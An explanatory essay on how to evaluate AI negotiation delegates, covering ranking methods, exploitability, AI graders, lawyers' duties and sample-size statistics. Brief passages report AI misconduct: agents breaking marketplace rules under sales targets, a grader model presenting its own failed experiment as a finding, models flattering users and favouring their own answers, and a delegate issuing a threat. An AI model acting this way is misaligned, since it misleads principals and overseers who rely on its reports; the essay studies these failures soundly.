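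Nash averaging's weights don't reflect how common a counterpart is in the market. In the Yale tournament, o3 took more than half the surplus from every other model, averaged over both roles, so Nash averaging would give o3 all the weight. The other models' scores would then depend only on how they did against o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 48% of the surplus in its completed deals with o3, GPT-4.1 took 32%, DeepSeek-V3 30% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29%. A customer whose suppliers all use DeepSeek-V3 could not tell from these scores what deals to expect.

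Nash averaging also suits negotiation badly, because it counts one side's gain as the other side's loss. In the tournament, a hard program gets 70 points against a flexible one, which gets 30, and two hard programs get 10 each. The hard program's advantage is 40 points, so Nash averaging gives it all the weight and ranks it first. But a principal whose counterpart is a hard program would get 30 points with a flexible delegate and only 10 with a hard one. Nash averaging also counts failed talks as a draw, although both principals get nothing.

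The evaluator could replace the advantage with what each delegate earns for its own principal. But she would then lose the guarantee that makes the method attractive, because games in which both sides can gain may have several equilibria, with different weights and rankings. The five-team tournament had two stable mixtures.

Nash averaging is therefore more useful for checking a public leaderboard than for choosing a delegate. If a delegate does much better in the plain average than in the Nash average, the evaluator should find out which opponents account for the difference. If they are a dozen near-copies of one weak model, she can count them as one.

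## Judging delegates that outperform human experts

Comparing a delegate with a human expert is useful while the delegate does worse, because the developer knows the expert's result is achievable. Once the delegate does better, the comparison no longer shows how much more it could gain.

Suppose a firm buys parts under contracts that cover price, delivery, guarantees and payment dates. Its best human buyers save an average of $50,000 a contract compared with buying from the next-best supplier, and a delegate saves $60,000. The delegate scores 120% of the expert result whether the most anyone could save is $61,000, which leaves the developer little to improve, or $100,000, which leaves her a lot. If the evaluator instead reports the share of human buyers that the delegate beats, the score stops at 100%, and a later version that saves $80,000 looks no better.

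Experts may also mistake a better move for an error. In 2016 the go program AlphaGo played a move so strange against the champion Lee Sedol that one commentator thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. The result of a single negotiation rarely shows whether a strange move was a mistake, since a good price may only mean that the supplier was eager to sell.

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3-30B, that learned to buy by practising with rewards that a program could calculate. Against a seller that begged for a quick deal, it closed 77% of its negotiations, fewer than leading models did, but it scored 0.695 on the study's measure of success, compared with 0.380 for GPT-5.4. A purchasing manager who read one of its failed negotiations might well have told it to be less stubborn,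 despite its higher score.

### Where delegates are already ahead

AI has beaten skilled people in only a few kinds of bargaining so far. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 did better than trained business students at haggling over a property, but not at negotiating a job offer. AI has also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers, though that task involves no secret limit to protect.

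No one has yet tested the models of late 2026 against experienced brokers, litigators or purchasing managers in their own fields, or in deals that take months and depend on a long relationship. A delegate may also do worse when people know it is an AI, a problem that *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) examines.

Large deals also require preparation, such as gathering facts and deciding which matter. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which models were stronger at clearly defined tasks than at ones that need judgment. Epoch's tasks aren't negotiations, but the results suggest that a delegate could haggle better than any human buyer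 and still prepare worse than a good one. In that case, the evaluator should keep the expert benchmark for preparation and find a different one for haggling.

### Solving the game

One replacement for the human expert is a perfect strategy, which gives an absolute scale. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented a nearly perfect strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. If the players take turns as dealer, no opponent can win more than a trivial amount from it on average. Software had already beaten professionals at this game in 2008, so for seven years a comparison with people could not show how far the best programs were from perfect play.

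With the solution, an evaluator can calculate how much a player gives away with each decision. She can also separate skill from position, because the solution proves that the dealer has a significant advantage. A player who only breaks even as dealer over many hands has therefore played badly. She can calculate an optimum for the machine sale too, if the rules are simple and she specifies how buyers respond.

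A negotiation in ordinary language has no fixed list of moves. The buyer may propose instalments, offer to collect the machine himself or mention that his father owned one like it. The poker game has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and solving it took more than 900 years of processor time. Two messages with ten million possible wordings each allow 10¹⁴ combinations. Even unlimited computing wouldn't be enough, because games in which both sides can gain from a deal may have many equilibria.

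### Finding out how much an opponent could win

Where nobody can calculate perfect play, an evaluator can look for an opponent that beats the delegate. A strategy's exploitability is the most that any opponent could win from it on average:

exploitability of σ = max over τ of E[w(τ, σ)],

where σ is the strategy under test, τ is an opponent's strategy and w is what the opponent wins. In two-player poker with alternating dealers, perfect play has an exploitability of zero.

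In no-limit poker, where players choose the size of their bets, the most an opponent could win against a bot is too hard to calculate. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) estimates it with a method called local best response, which uses a program that has the bot's strategy but not its cards. The program first assigns equal probability to every hand the bot could hold. Each time the bot acts, the program multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the bot would act that way with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

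The program then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead. It assumes that the bot will either fold immediately or stay in without any further betting. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, and the program can either pass or bet another 100. It has a 40% chance of winning if it passes, so passing is worth 40 chips. If it bets, the bot will fold half the time. The program beats the hands that don't fold only 30% of the time, but the bet is still worth more than passing:

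0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 45 chips.

Lisý and Bowling measured results in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets at the start of a hand. When the top three bots in a 2016 competition played one another, the margins were under 24 of these units a hand. Yet local best response showed that the second- and third-placed bots, and two older ones, could each lose more than 3,180 a hand to the right opponent, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750. The winner was not tested. The third-placed bot had lost to the second but was harder to exploit.

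The competition had not exposed these weaknesses because the bots resembled one another. Each grouped similar hands together and planned for only a few bet sizes. Lisý and Bowling blame the grouping of hands for most of the losses, while *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) stresses how the bots handled unfamiliar bets. Delegates that have mostly negotiated with other language models could have similar weaknesses, and a tournament among them might not reveal any.

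A large loss to local best response proves that a strategy has a weakness, but a small loss doesn't prove that it is safe. Against one bot, local best response lost 536 units a hand, though a perfect opponent with the same choice of bets would have won 90. It also tended to bet too early. Against one of the older bots, it won 619 units a hand when it could bet from the start and 5,062 when Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) replaces the fixed rule with an opponent that learns to exploit the strategy, which can find weaknesses that a one-step search misses.

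### Exploiting a seller's delegate

The same updating can expose a leak in a negotiation. Suppose the owner's lowest price is equally likely to be $6,000 or $7,500, and she accepts any offer that meets it. A buyer who would pay up to $9,600 can make one final offer. If he offers $7,500, she always accepts and he gains $2,100. If he offers $6,000, he gains $3,600 half the time, or $1,800 on average, so $7,500 is the better offer.

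Now suppose the delegate describes the owner as "flexible" in 60% of negotiations when her limit is $6,000, but in only 20% when it is $7,500. A buyer who knows this and sees the word raises his estimate of the chance of the lower limit to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. An offer of $6,000 is now worth $2,700 to him, so he makes it. An owner with the lower limit loses $1,500 whenever her delegate uses the word, or $900 a sale on average. A broker reading a few transcripts would probably see nothing wrong with the word.

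To find this leak, the evaluator has to run the delegate many times with different limits and count its replies. She can do this with a delegate she controls, but a vendor may not allow it. She also can't try every possible message, so she will learn only about the leaks her opponent finds. If she trains that opponent, the ban on prompt injection should apply to the opponent too, or she should report prompt injections separately.

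Low exploitability is also a poor goal by itself. A poker player who always folds still loses the forced bets, but a negotiation delegate that rejects every offer loses nothing to its counterpart. Its exploitability is zero, but it also earns no surplus for its principal. An evaluator therefore needs to report both how much the delegate earns from ordinary counterparts and how much a specially trained counterpart can take from it.

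### Grading each move

Chess players check their games with engines, programs that play far better than any person. An engine estimates the value of the position after the best move and after the move the player chose. If the best move would have left her 0.8 of a pawn ahead and her own move left her 0.3 ahead, her move was half a pawn worse. A player can lose the game and still learn that most of her moves were excellent.

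This requires an engine stronger than the player and a position the engine can evaluate. In chess, both sides see the whole board, but in a negotiation, a seller may not know the buyer's limit. Refusing $8,000 for the machine may be excellent if the buyer would pay $9,600 and terrible if he has reached his limit. The value of the refusal also depends on what he infers from it and what the delegate does next. Evaluators have no engine that can reliably calculate all this, except in simulators with scripted counterparts.

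Evaluators could ask a strong language model to grade moves by how clever they seem, but that might reward moves that don't improve the outcome. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, required agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The agents also understood what the other side wanted when they had that information, yet didn't reliably use it to get more for themselves. A grader that rewarded insight into the counterpart would therefore have overrated them.

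A slower option is to rerun the negotiation from the disputed message with each of two replies. If final prices have a standard deviation of $800, an evaluator needs about 40 runs of each reply for an 80% chance of detecting a $500 difference, and about 1,000 for a $100 difference. Even then, she learns only which reply works better for this delegate with these simulated buyers. For example, a bold refusal may look like a mistake only because the delegate doesn't know how to follow it up.

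### Using newer delegates as the reference

The easiest replacement for the human expert is a better delegate. An evaluator gives the old and new versions the same contracts and the same counterparts. If the new version saves $66,000 a contract and the old one saved $60,000, the old one was missing at least $6,000 a contract. Unlike the first three methods, this one works in ordinary language and needs no special access, as long as the old version and the counterparts remain available.

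But a delegate's percentage falls when a better version becomes the reference. The old delegate scores 91% against the version that saves $66,000 and 86% against a later one that saves $70,000, although its bargaining hasn't changed. The evaluator should therefore publish the savings in dollars and the date of the reference along with the percentage. She also can't infer from smaller improvements that the delegates are near the best achievable result, because developers may have run out of ideas.

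Successive models can share a weakness too. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening offers largely determined their agents' final agreements, whatever each side valued most. If an old model and its successor both follow the opening offer, comparing them won't reveal how much value they lose by doing so. The evaluator should include different kinds of bargainers as references, as *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) does in a tournament of language models with rule-based, search, optimisation and learned negotiators. The small trained buyer would also be a good reference, since its lead over GPT-5.4 exposed a much larger shortfall than comparing general-purpose models would have.

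### Experts as auditors

An expert who can no longer outbargain the delegate can still check its work. A broker, for example, can tell whether the delegate invented a bid, misread the contract or promised delivery on a day when no truck is available. She needs records and knowledge of the trade to check these things, but she doesn't need to be able to negotiate a better price herself.

The broker's opinion of the bargaining itself is less reliable, but the evaluator can test it. The evaluator could pick 40 moments where the broker would have replied differently from the delegate and run both replies. If the broker's reply earns more in only 12 of them, her disagreement is weak evidence that the delegate made a mistake. If most of those 12 involve worn parts that the delegate overlooked, the evaluator should keep asking her about worn parts.

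AI could help the expert find problems in long transcripts, but she may not know when to trust it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experimental studies, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. This suggests having the expert make the final judgment on matters such as worn parts, and using reruns to judge the timing of concessions.

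An evaluator can check whether an assistant helps brokers by planting known errors in some transcripts. If brokers find 60% of the errors alone and 80% with the assistant, it is useful. She should also have the assistant criticise sound transcripts, because an assistant that convinces brokers of mistakes that aren't there is worse than none.

### AI graders

AI graders may soon be better than experts at parts of this work. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of academic articles with reviews that well-paid human experts had written and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure. But reviewers can find most of what they need in the article itself, whereas the most important fact for judging a negotiation, how much more the counterpart would have conceded, is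 usually missing from the transcript.

Hong reports that model graders also preferred their own output to better human work. This is particularly worrying if the delegate and the grader are the same model, because the grader might then mark down a human buyer or a rival delegate for bargaining better in an unfamiliar way.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this bias among eight models that answered 620 medical questions and then ranked all the answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, they calculated

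bias = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote it.

The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. Because every judge ranks the same answer, a model can't get a high bias score just by writing good answers. Revealing the writers' names reduced the bias by less than a tenth of a place, so hiding them doesn't remove the bias. Giving the judges a list of criteria didn't remove it either.

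Some of this may reflect a judge's errors about the task rather than a preference for its own answers. A model that wrongly treats late payment as something suppliers never accept won't propose it, and may also mark down a delegate that does. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to separate the two by controlling for each judge's general judging ability, using comparably able stand-ins. Measured self-preference fell by almost 99% on average on a set of maths problems, but seven of 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers on a multiple-choice test.

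Either cause can lead an evaluator to rank the wrong delegate first, but the remedies differ. Excluding graders from the delegate's own model family helps if graders favor a familiar style, and she can do this if she follows Ansari and colleagues' advice to use several families. It won't help if graders from every family misjudge late payment in the same way. In that case, she needs results from negotiations in which some buyers asked for late payment and others didn't.

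She should also check tests that an AI grader designs for itself. In Epoch's October study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models in an experiment too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader that made this mistake when rerunning a negotiation could treat a simulated supplier's missing replies as refusals and conclude that the delegate had been right to accept a poor offer.

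### Whether lawyers must match the machine

If delegates become better than lawyers at settling cases, a client may ask why her lawyer didn't use one. Suppose the lawyer settles her claim for $200,000, and a delegate would have averaged $215,000 in similar cases. He did what most competent lawyers do, but the client still got less than she might have.

In ordinary negligence law, following common practice isn't always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about if the tugs had carried working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners of these two liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

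Professionals usually get more protection. Choi's *AI Malpractice* explains that malpractice law replaces the ordinary test of reasonable care with one based on customary care. A lawyer who negotiates without AI is therefore fairly safe from liability while most of his colleagues do the same, but less safe once most of them use it.

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) argues that existing malpractice law will require doctors to use machine diagnosis once it is demonstrably better, and warns that this could make medicine rely on it too much. Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) goes further, proposing that once computers are safer than people, people should be judged by what a computer would have done. By that standard, the lawyer might have to explain why he didn't obtain the missing $15,000, even if none of his colleagues could have.

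Berz sets a more demanding condition in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. She argues that doctors have a duty to rely on AI only if institutions have endorsed it and it is transparent enough for the doctor to make an informed judgment about the patient. The same condition is sensible for settlements, because an average advantage of $15,000 could come entirely from car accident cases, and a lawyer with a medical claim needs to know that before he follows the delegate.

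Lawyers will probably have a duty to consult AI about the value of a claim before they have a duty to let it negotiate, because researchers can compare its valuations with actual verdicts but have not yet tested whether it bargains better than lawyers. Even with such a duty, the client would have to prove that the delegate would have helped in her case.

### Clients who second-guess their lawyers

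Robert (2026) reports in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* that more clients now ask AI for legal guidance before they begin working with a lawyer. In *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, a November 2026 report from the legal news service Law360, attorneys complain that this makes cases harder to settle. They say AI gives clients unrealistic expectations and irrelevant or inaccurate case law, and leads them to second-guess their lawyers more often.

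Lawyers aren't neutral on this, and some of their advice deserves a second opinion. If Miriam Ziegelheim's account of her divorce was true, an AI would have been right to correct her lawyer's low estimate, even though the correction would have made her case harder to settle.

The AI may also tell clients what they want to hear. According to Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research*, a federal judge in Connecticut warned that generative AI "aims to please" and can misstate the law. An evaluator can test for this by giving a model the same case file twice, asking it to advise the plaintiff once and the defendant once. If it values the claim at $300,000 when advising the plaintiff and $100,000 when advising the defendant, it will encourage both to reject a reasonable settlement.

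### What the principal still decides

A delegate's bargaining skill, however great, isn't evidence of what its principal wants. The job candidate who put the cost of a June start at $2,000 may decide that she won't give up her trip at any price, because her father is ill and may not be able to travel again. In that case, a delegate that skillfully negotiates another $15,000 for a June start has gotten her a deal she doesn't want.

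The delegate may still know more about the facts than the job candidate it represents. A good representative would tell her that firms rarely withdraw an offer over a start date, or that her salary target is too low, and she may change her mind. But if she understands the facts and still wants to start in September, the evaluator should score the delegate on how well it gets her that start date.

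The hardest objection is that people predict their own preferences badly. After years of working for a client, a delegate might predict better than she can which job she will be glad she took. That gives her a reason to listen to its prediction, but it doesn't justify the delegate overruling her, because she has to live with the job and may care about keeping a promise to her father even if she would be happier breaking it. Letting the delegate define her interests would also make the evaluation circular, because it could turn any result into a success by deciding that she really wanted it.

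Lawyers already accept a similar limit: the client decides whether to settle, however much more the lawyer knows. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a guideline on the scope of representation and client authority. A principal can give a delegate wide authority in advance, or use the AI only as an adviser or coach, the other two roles in *Choose Your Agent*.

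The owner of the machine doesn't have to understand every move her delegate makes to keep this authority. She may not know whether it was right to refuse $8,800 on Tuesday, but she can still decide whether she wants to be responsible for the buyer's repairs for the next two years. The delegate should ask her before it agrees to that.

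## A complete assessment with numbers

An evaluator can combine the yardsticks in one assessment of the delegate that sells the machine. The assessment below and all its results are invented, but real studies have the same problems.

### What to decide before the first sale

The evaluator writes down her choices before she sees any results, because each of them can change a score.

| Condition | Her choice |
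|---|---|
| Protocol | The seller's side chats with a buyer, then names one price and one collection date. The buyer accepts or leaves, and a dealer takes any unsold machine for $6,000. |
| Conduct | The seller's side may keep the owner's limit secret. It may not lie about faults, repairs or rival bids, or use prompt injection. |
| Information | The delegate and the experts know the dealer's price and the range of buyers' limits. They can question a simulated owner for ten minutes. |
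| Counterpart pool | Software plays buyers whose limits run evenly from $6,000 to $10,000. They give no hints about their limits and don't mind when they collect. |
| Expert panel | She picks 40 brokers at random from those in a trade directory with at least five years' experience. Each makes ten sales. |
| Expert pay | Brokers get an hourly fee plus a tenth of the owner's surplus. |
| Main result | She compares average surplus over 400 sales by each side. A machine that goes to the dealer counts as $0. |

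The owner mentions the Friday delivery and the $900 storage cost only if someone asks about a deadline. The evaluator deducts any storage cost from the surplus.

How the brokers are paid matters a great deal under this protocol. Suppose they instead earned 10% of the price, and nothing when the dealer took the machine. A broker would do best by asking $6,000, because every buyer would accept and she would earn $600 a sale. Asking $8,000 would earn her only $400 on average. The owner would get no surplus, so almost any delegate would beat the panel.

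Experts also need time to prepare. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, paid 24 researchers to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with the same time and computing budgets, and the best attempt became the baseline. The evaluator uses the brokers' average instead, because the owner will hire only one broker. She will also publish the number of brokers and their qualifications. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, requires at least these two details for human baselines.

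Her protocol makes the optimum easy to calculate, but it leaves brokers no chance to read a buyer's face or haggle. It mainly tests whether they ask the owner the right questions and choose a sensible price.

### The scores

The experts average $780 a sale and the delegate averages $850. When the evaluator gives the delegate a full written statement of the owner's interests and reruns it on the same 400 buyers, the delegate averages $940. The two optima are those calculated earlier for a seller who may name one price.

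| Reference | Average surplus | Delegate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free experts | $780 | 850/780 = 109% |
| Ex-ante optimum | $1,000 | 850/1,000 = 85% |
| Hindsight optimum | $2,000 | 850/2,000 = 42.5% |

The delegate falls $150 short of the ex-ante optimum. The written statement recovered $90 of that shortfall, so missing knowledge accounts for $90 and poor bargaining for the remaining $60.

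An evaluator can find the causes of both losses in the records. In the first run, the delegate sold to 200 buyers and let 40 of them collect after Friday because it hadn't asked the owner about a deadline. Storing those 40 machines cost $36,000, or $90 for each of the 400 sales. The $60 loss came from erratic pricing. The delegate asked $7,510 about half the time and $8,490 the other half, and either price earns $940 on average. Its average asking price was $8,000, the best price, so an evaluator who checked only the average would have missed the problem.

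The developer should therefore improve the interview first. Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about its book exchange, where the agents traded well but knew too little about their readers. Zhang and colleagues divide the gap differently because their delegates have no principal to interview. For Claude Opus 4.6, they attribute 18% of the gap to misjudging the counterpart and 53% to uncertainty that correct probabilities would not have removed. The other 29% remained even when the model had the counterpart's true values.

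### How much could be luck

Results vary widely from sale to sale. At a price of $8,000, half the buyers bring in $2,000 of surplus and half bring in nothing, which gives a standard deviation of $1,000. The evaluator uses that figure for both groups. The standard error, which measures how far an average typically strays from its true value, is

1,000/√400 = $50.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or $98, on either side of each average. The delegate's true average is therefore probably between $752 and $948, and the experts' between $682 and $878.

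The margin on the $70 lead is larger because both averages are uncertain. Its standard error is √(50² + 50²), or about $71, so the interval runs from −$69 to $209. The delegate may be much better than the experts or somewhat worse, so the evaluator can't claim that it beats them or that they are equally good. The 109% could be anything from about 92% to 130%.

The comparison with the ex-ante optimum is more certain, because the evaluator calculated the optimum's value of $1,000 and only the delegate's average is subject to luck. The delegate's measured score is 85%, but its true score could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, so it almost certainly falls short of the optimum.

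Even the $98 is too small for the experts if some brokers are better than others, since ten sales by one broker are not ten independent observations. Suppose brokers' true averages have a standard deviation of $200, which leaves a variance of 960,000 within each broker's sales. The panel's standard error is then

√(40,000/number of brokers + 960,000/number of sales).

With 40 brokers, the margin is $114. If only ten brokers had made the 400 sales, it would have been $157, and more sales by those ten could not have reduced it below $124. The evaluator therefore has to recruit more brokers to learn about brokers in general.

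This correction can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger. Liu handles the same problem by resampling whole situations, because each one appears in seven versions with the same parameters but different counterpart tactics. According to NIST, the US standards agency, statistical models that estimate several sources of variation together often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

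### How many sales would settle it

The evaluator will call a lead established if it is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. But the lead she measures will sometimes fall below the true one. To clear that bar 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in all. If d is the lead and V is the variance of the difference between one delegate sale and one expert sale, this gives

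n = 2.80² × V/d².

When each side meets different buyers, V is 1,000² + 1,000², or 2,000,000. For a lead of $70, n is about 3,200 sales per group.

She can cut this drastically by matching the buyers. If a broker and the delegate each meet a buyer with the same limit, an easy buyer helps both of them and a hard one hurts both, so much of the luck cancels out. With a correlation of 0.8 between their results,

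V = 2,000,000 − 2 × 0.8 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 400,000,

and n falls to about 640 matched pairs. At an average of $78 in surplus pay for each expert sale, that saves about $200,000. She should estimate the correlation in a small trial first, because at 0.5 she would need 1,600 pairs.

Matching would have helped in the original test too. With 400 matched pairs and the same averages, the interval for the lead would have run from $8 to $132, which excludes zero, so she could have concluded that the lead was real. But she would have been a little lucky, since a test of that size has only about a 60% chance of detecting a true lead of $70.

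Existing studies use matching. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same 1,800 negotiations. Anthropic estimated the $2.68 advantage of Opus sellers from 161 items that sold in at least two of its four markets, so that price differences between items, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, didn't obscure it.

Repeating the delegate's sales also reduces the number of pairs needed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that the variation between a model's answers to the same question is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. If the delegate's own variation accounts for 150,000 of the 400,000 above, averaging five runs with each buyer reduces V to 280,000 and the requirement to about 450 pairs. The evaluator can't do the same with a broker, who would remember the buyer.

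In a sale this simple, she could instead remove most of the luck by scoring each price that a side named by what it earns on average, rather than by what the buyers happened to pay, and deducting storage as before. This works only while she knows how every buyer responds to every offer, so for haggling with real people she has to plan on the larger numbers.

### What a few dozen sessions can show

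Many human studies have far fewer sessions. With 40 sales by the delegate and 40 by the experts, to different buyers, the smallest lead that the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting is about $627. The experts average $780, so the delegate would have to average more than $1,400. No honest delegate can average more than $1,000 under these rules, so the evaluator would probably miss even a perfect delegate's lead of $220. Matching the buyers reduces the detectable lead to about $280, which is still more than $220.

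If the true lead is $70, this small study has about a 6% chance of finding a significant difference. To be significant, a measured lead would have to be at least $438, about six times the true one. A striking result from a small study can therefore mislead a customer more than a result that isn't significant.

Small samples are enough to detect large differences. Zhu and colleagues could establish GPT-5's lead in the property sale with 68 sessions because the lead was large, but 40 sessions were too few to give a clear result in the hiring exercise. In Anthropic's marketplace, an item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell when Opus offered it. That difference was not statistically significant, though one of that size would matter to a firm selling hundreds of machines.

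### Which yardstick settles which decision

When deciding whom to hire, the owner should compare what she would keep after fees, based on results from brokers on their usual pay and buyers like hers. The conflict-free panel isn't for hire, but suppose ordinary brokers did as well as the panel and charged $300 a machine, while the delegate cost $50. She would keep $480 with a broker and $800 with the delegate. The margin of error on that $320 difference is still about $139, so she can confidently choose the delegate even though nobody has established that it sells better.

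A developer who wants to improve the delegate should use the ex-ante optimum and the breakdown of the shortfall. She can't learn about the missed deadlines or the erratic prices from the delegate's 9% lead over the experts. The hindsight optimum isn't much help either, because $1,000 of the $1,150 gap comes from information that buyers kept private.

A complaint concerns one sale, so the standard is what a competent and loyal representative would have done. Suppose one of the 40 owners who paid for storage complains. If 36 of the 40 brokers asked about a deadline, the delegate was careless not to, and its good average doesn't excuse that. An owner whose buyer walked away from $8,490 has a weaker case, because a competent broker might have asked that much too.

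To certify a delegate, a regulator needs to apply the same minimum standard to many sales and set a limit on the failure rate. The delegate missed the deadline in 10% of its sales, with an interval of roughly 7% to 13%, so it would fail a 5% limit. A delegate with no failures in 300 independent sales would pass a 1% limit at 95% confidence, because a delegate with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 4.9% chance of getting that result (0.99³⁰⁰). Certifying a rate below 0.1% at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 sales without a failure.

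People can't read that many transcripts cheaply, so an AI judge may have to look for lies. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats certification as a statistical test and uses a small set of human-labelled cases to estimate the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge catches 90% of lies, wrongly flags 2% of honest sales, and flags 7% of sales overall. The true rate is then about

(0.07 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 5.7%.

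The error rates are also estimates, so the margin around the 5.7% has to include their uncertainty. The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add further uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that in two applications ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than they should have been. A regulator who ignored this added uncertainty could certify a delegate that exceeds the limit.

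### Results that mislead

A model can do well on average and still handle individual negotiations carelessly. Among the 17 models that Liu tested, those that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful to their principals, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the best model breached a duty in 18% of its agreements. In one billing dispute, the model told the company that its client would complain to the authorities unless she got at least $145, and the company paid exactly that amount.

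Pressure to perform can lead agents to raise their scores by breaking rules. *BazaarBench* (2026) tested AI agents that buy and sell for consumers. The agents committed to 1,457 deals without sales targets and deadlines, and 1,921 with them. Their attempts to promise the same item to several buyers also rose from 71 to 107, although nobody had told them to break the rules. Counting only the deals would show an improvement of almost a third and miss the additional violations.

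Weak counterparts also make a delegate look better than it is. In Anthropic's marketplace, Opus sellers averaged $24.18 when the buyer's agent was Haiku and $18.63 when it was another Opus. The items weren't all the same, so the buyer's model may not explain the whole difference. Still, a test with only Haiku buyers would probably have overstated what Opus earns from stronger buyers.

A ceiling based on the wrong distribution is harder to notice. If the evaluator had believed that buyers' limits ran up to $12,000, she would have calculated an optimum of $1,500 and given the delegate 57%, a plausible score for a mediocre delegate. She could have caught the error by counting acceptances. Under that distribution, about 267 of the 400 buyers should have accepted the prices the delegate asked, but only 200 did.

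Changing the price data can affect models' scores more than their rankings. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented price ranges with price histories for 831 Amazon products, the ranking of 11 models stayed much the same, although the stronger models tended to score higher than before and the weaker ones lower.

| Misleading result | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A high average hides negligent single deals | Some owners suffer large losses that a routine question would have prevented | Review the worst sales and a random sample with the negligence form, and report the failure rate beside the average |
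| Forbidden conduct raises the score | Transcripts contain false claims, and the average falls when the evaluator reruns those sales without them | Use the honest reruns for the score and report every breach |
| The pool is weak | The delegate's lead shrinks or disappears against tougher counterparts | Add tougher counterparts and report results for each type |
| The experts are underpaid | They settle early or ask low prices, and do better when their pay depends on the surplus | Repeat the expert sales with better incentives before comparing |
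| The ceiling comes from the wrong distribution | Honest delegates average more than 100%, or buyers accept much more or less often than the calculation predicts | Check the range against sales records and report a score for each plausible range |
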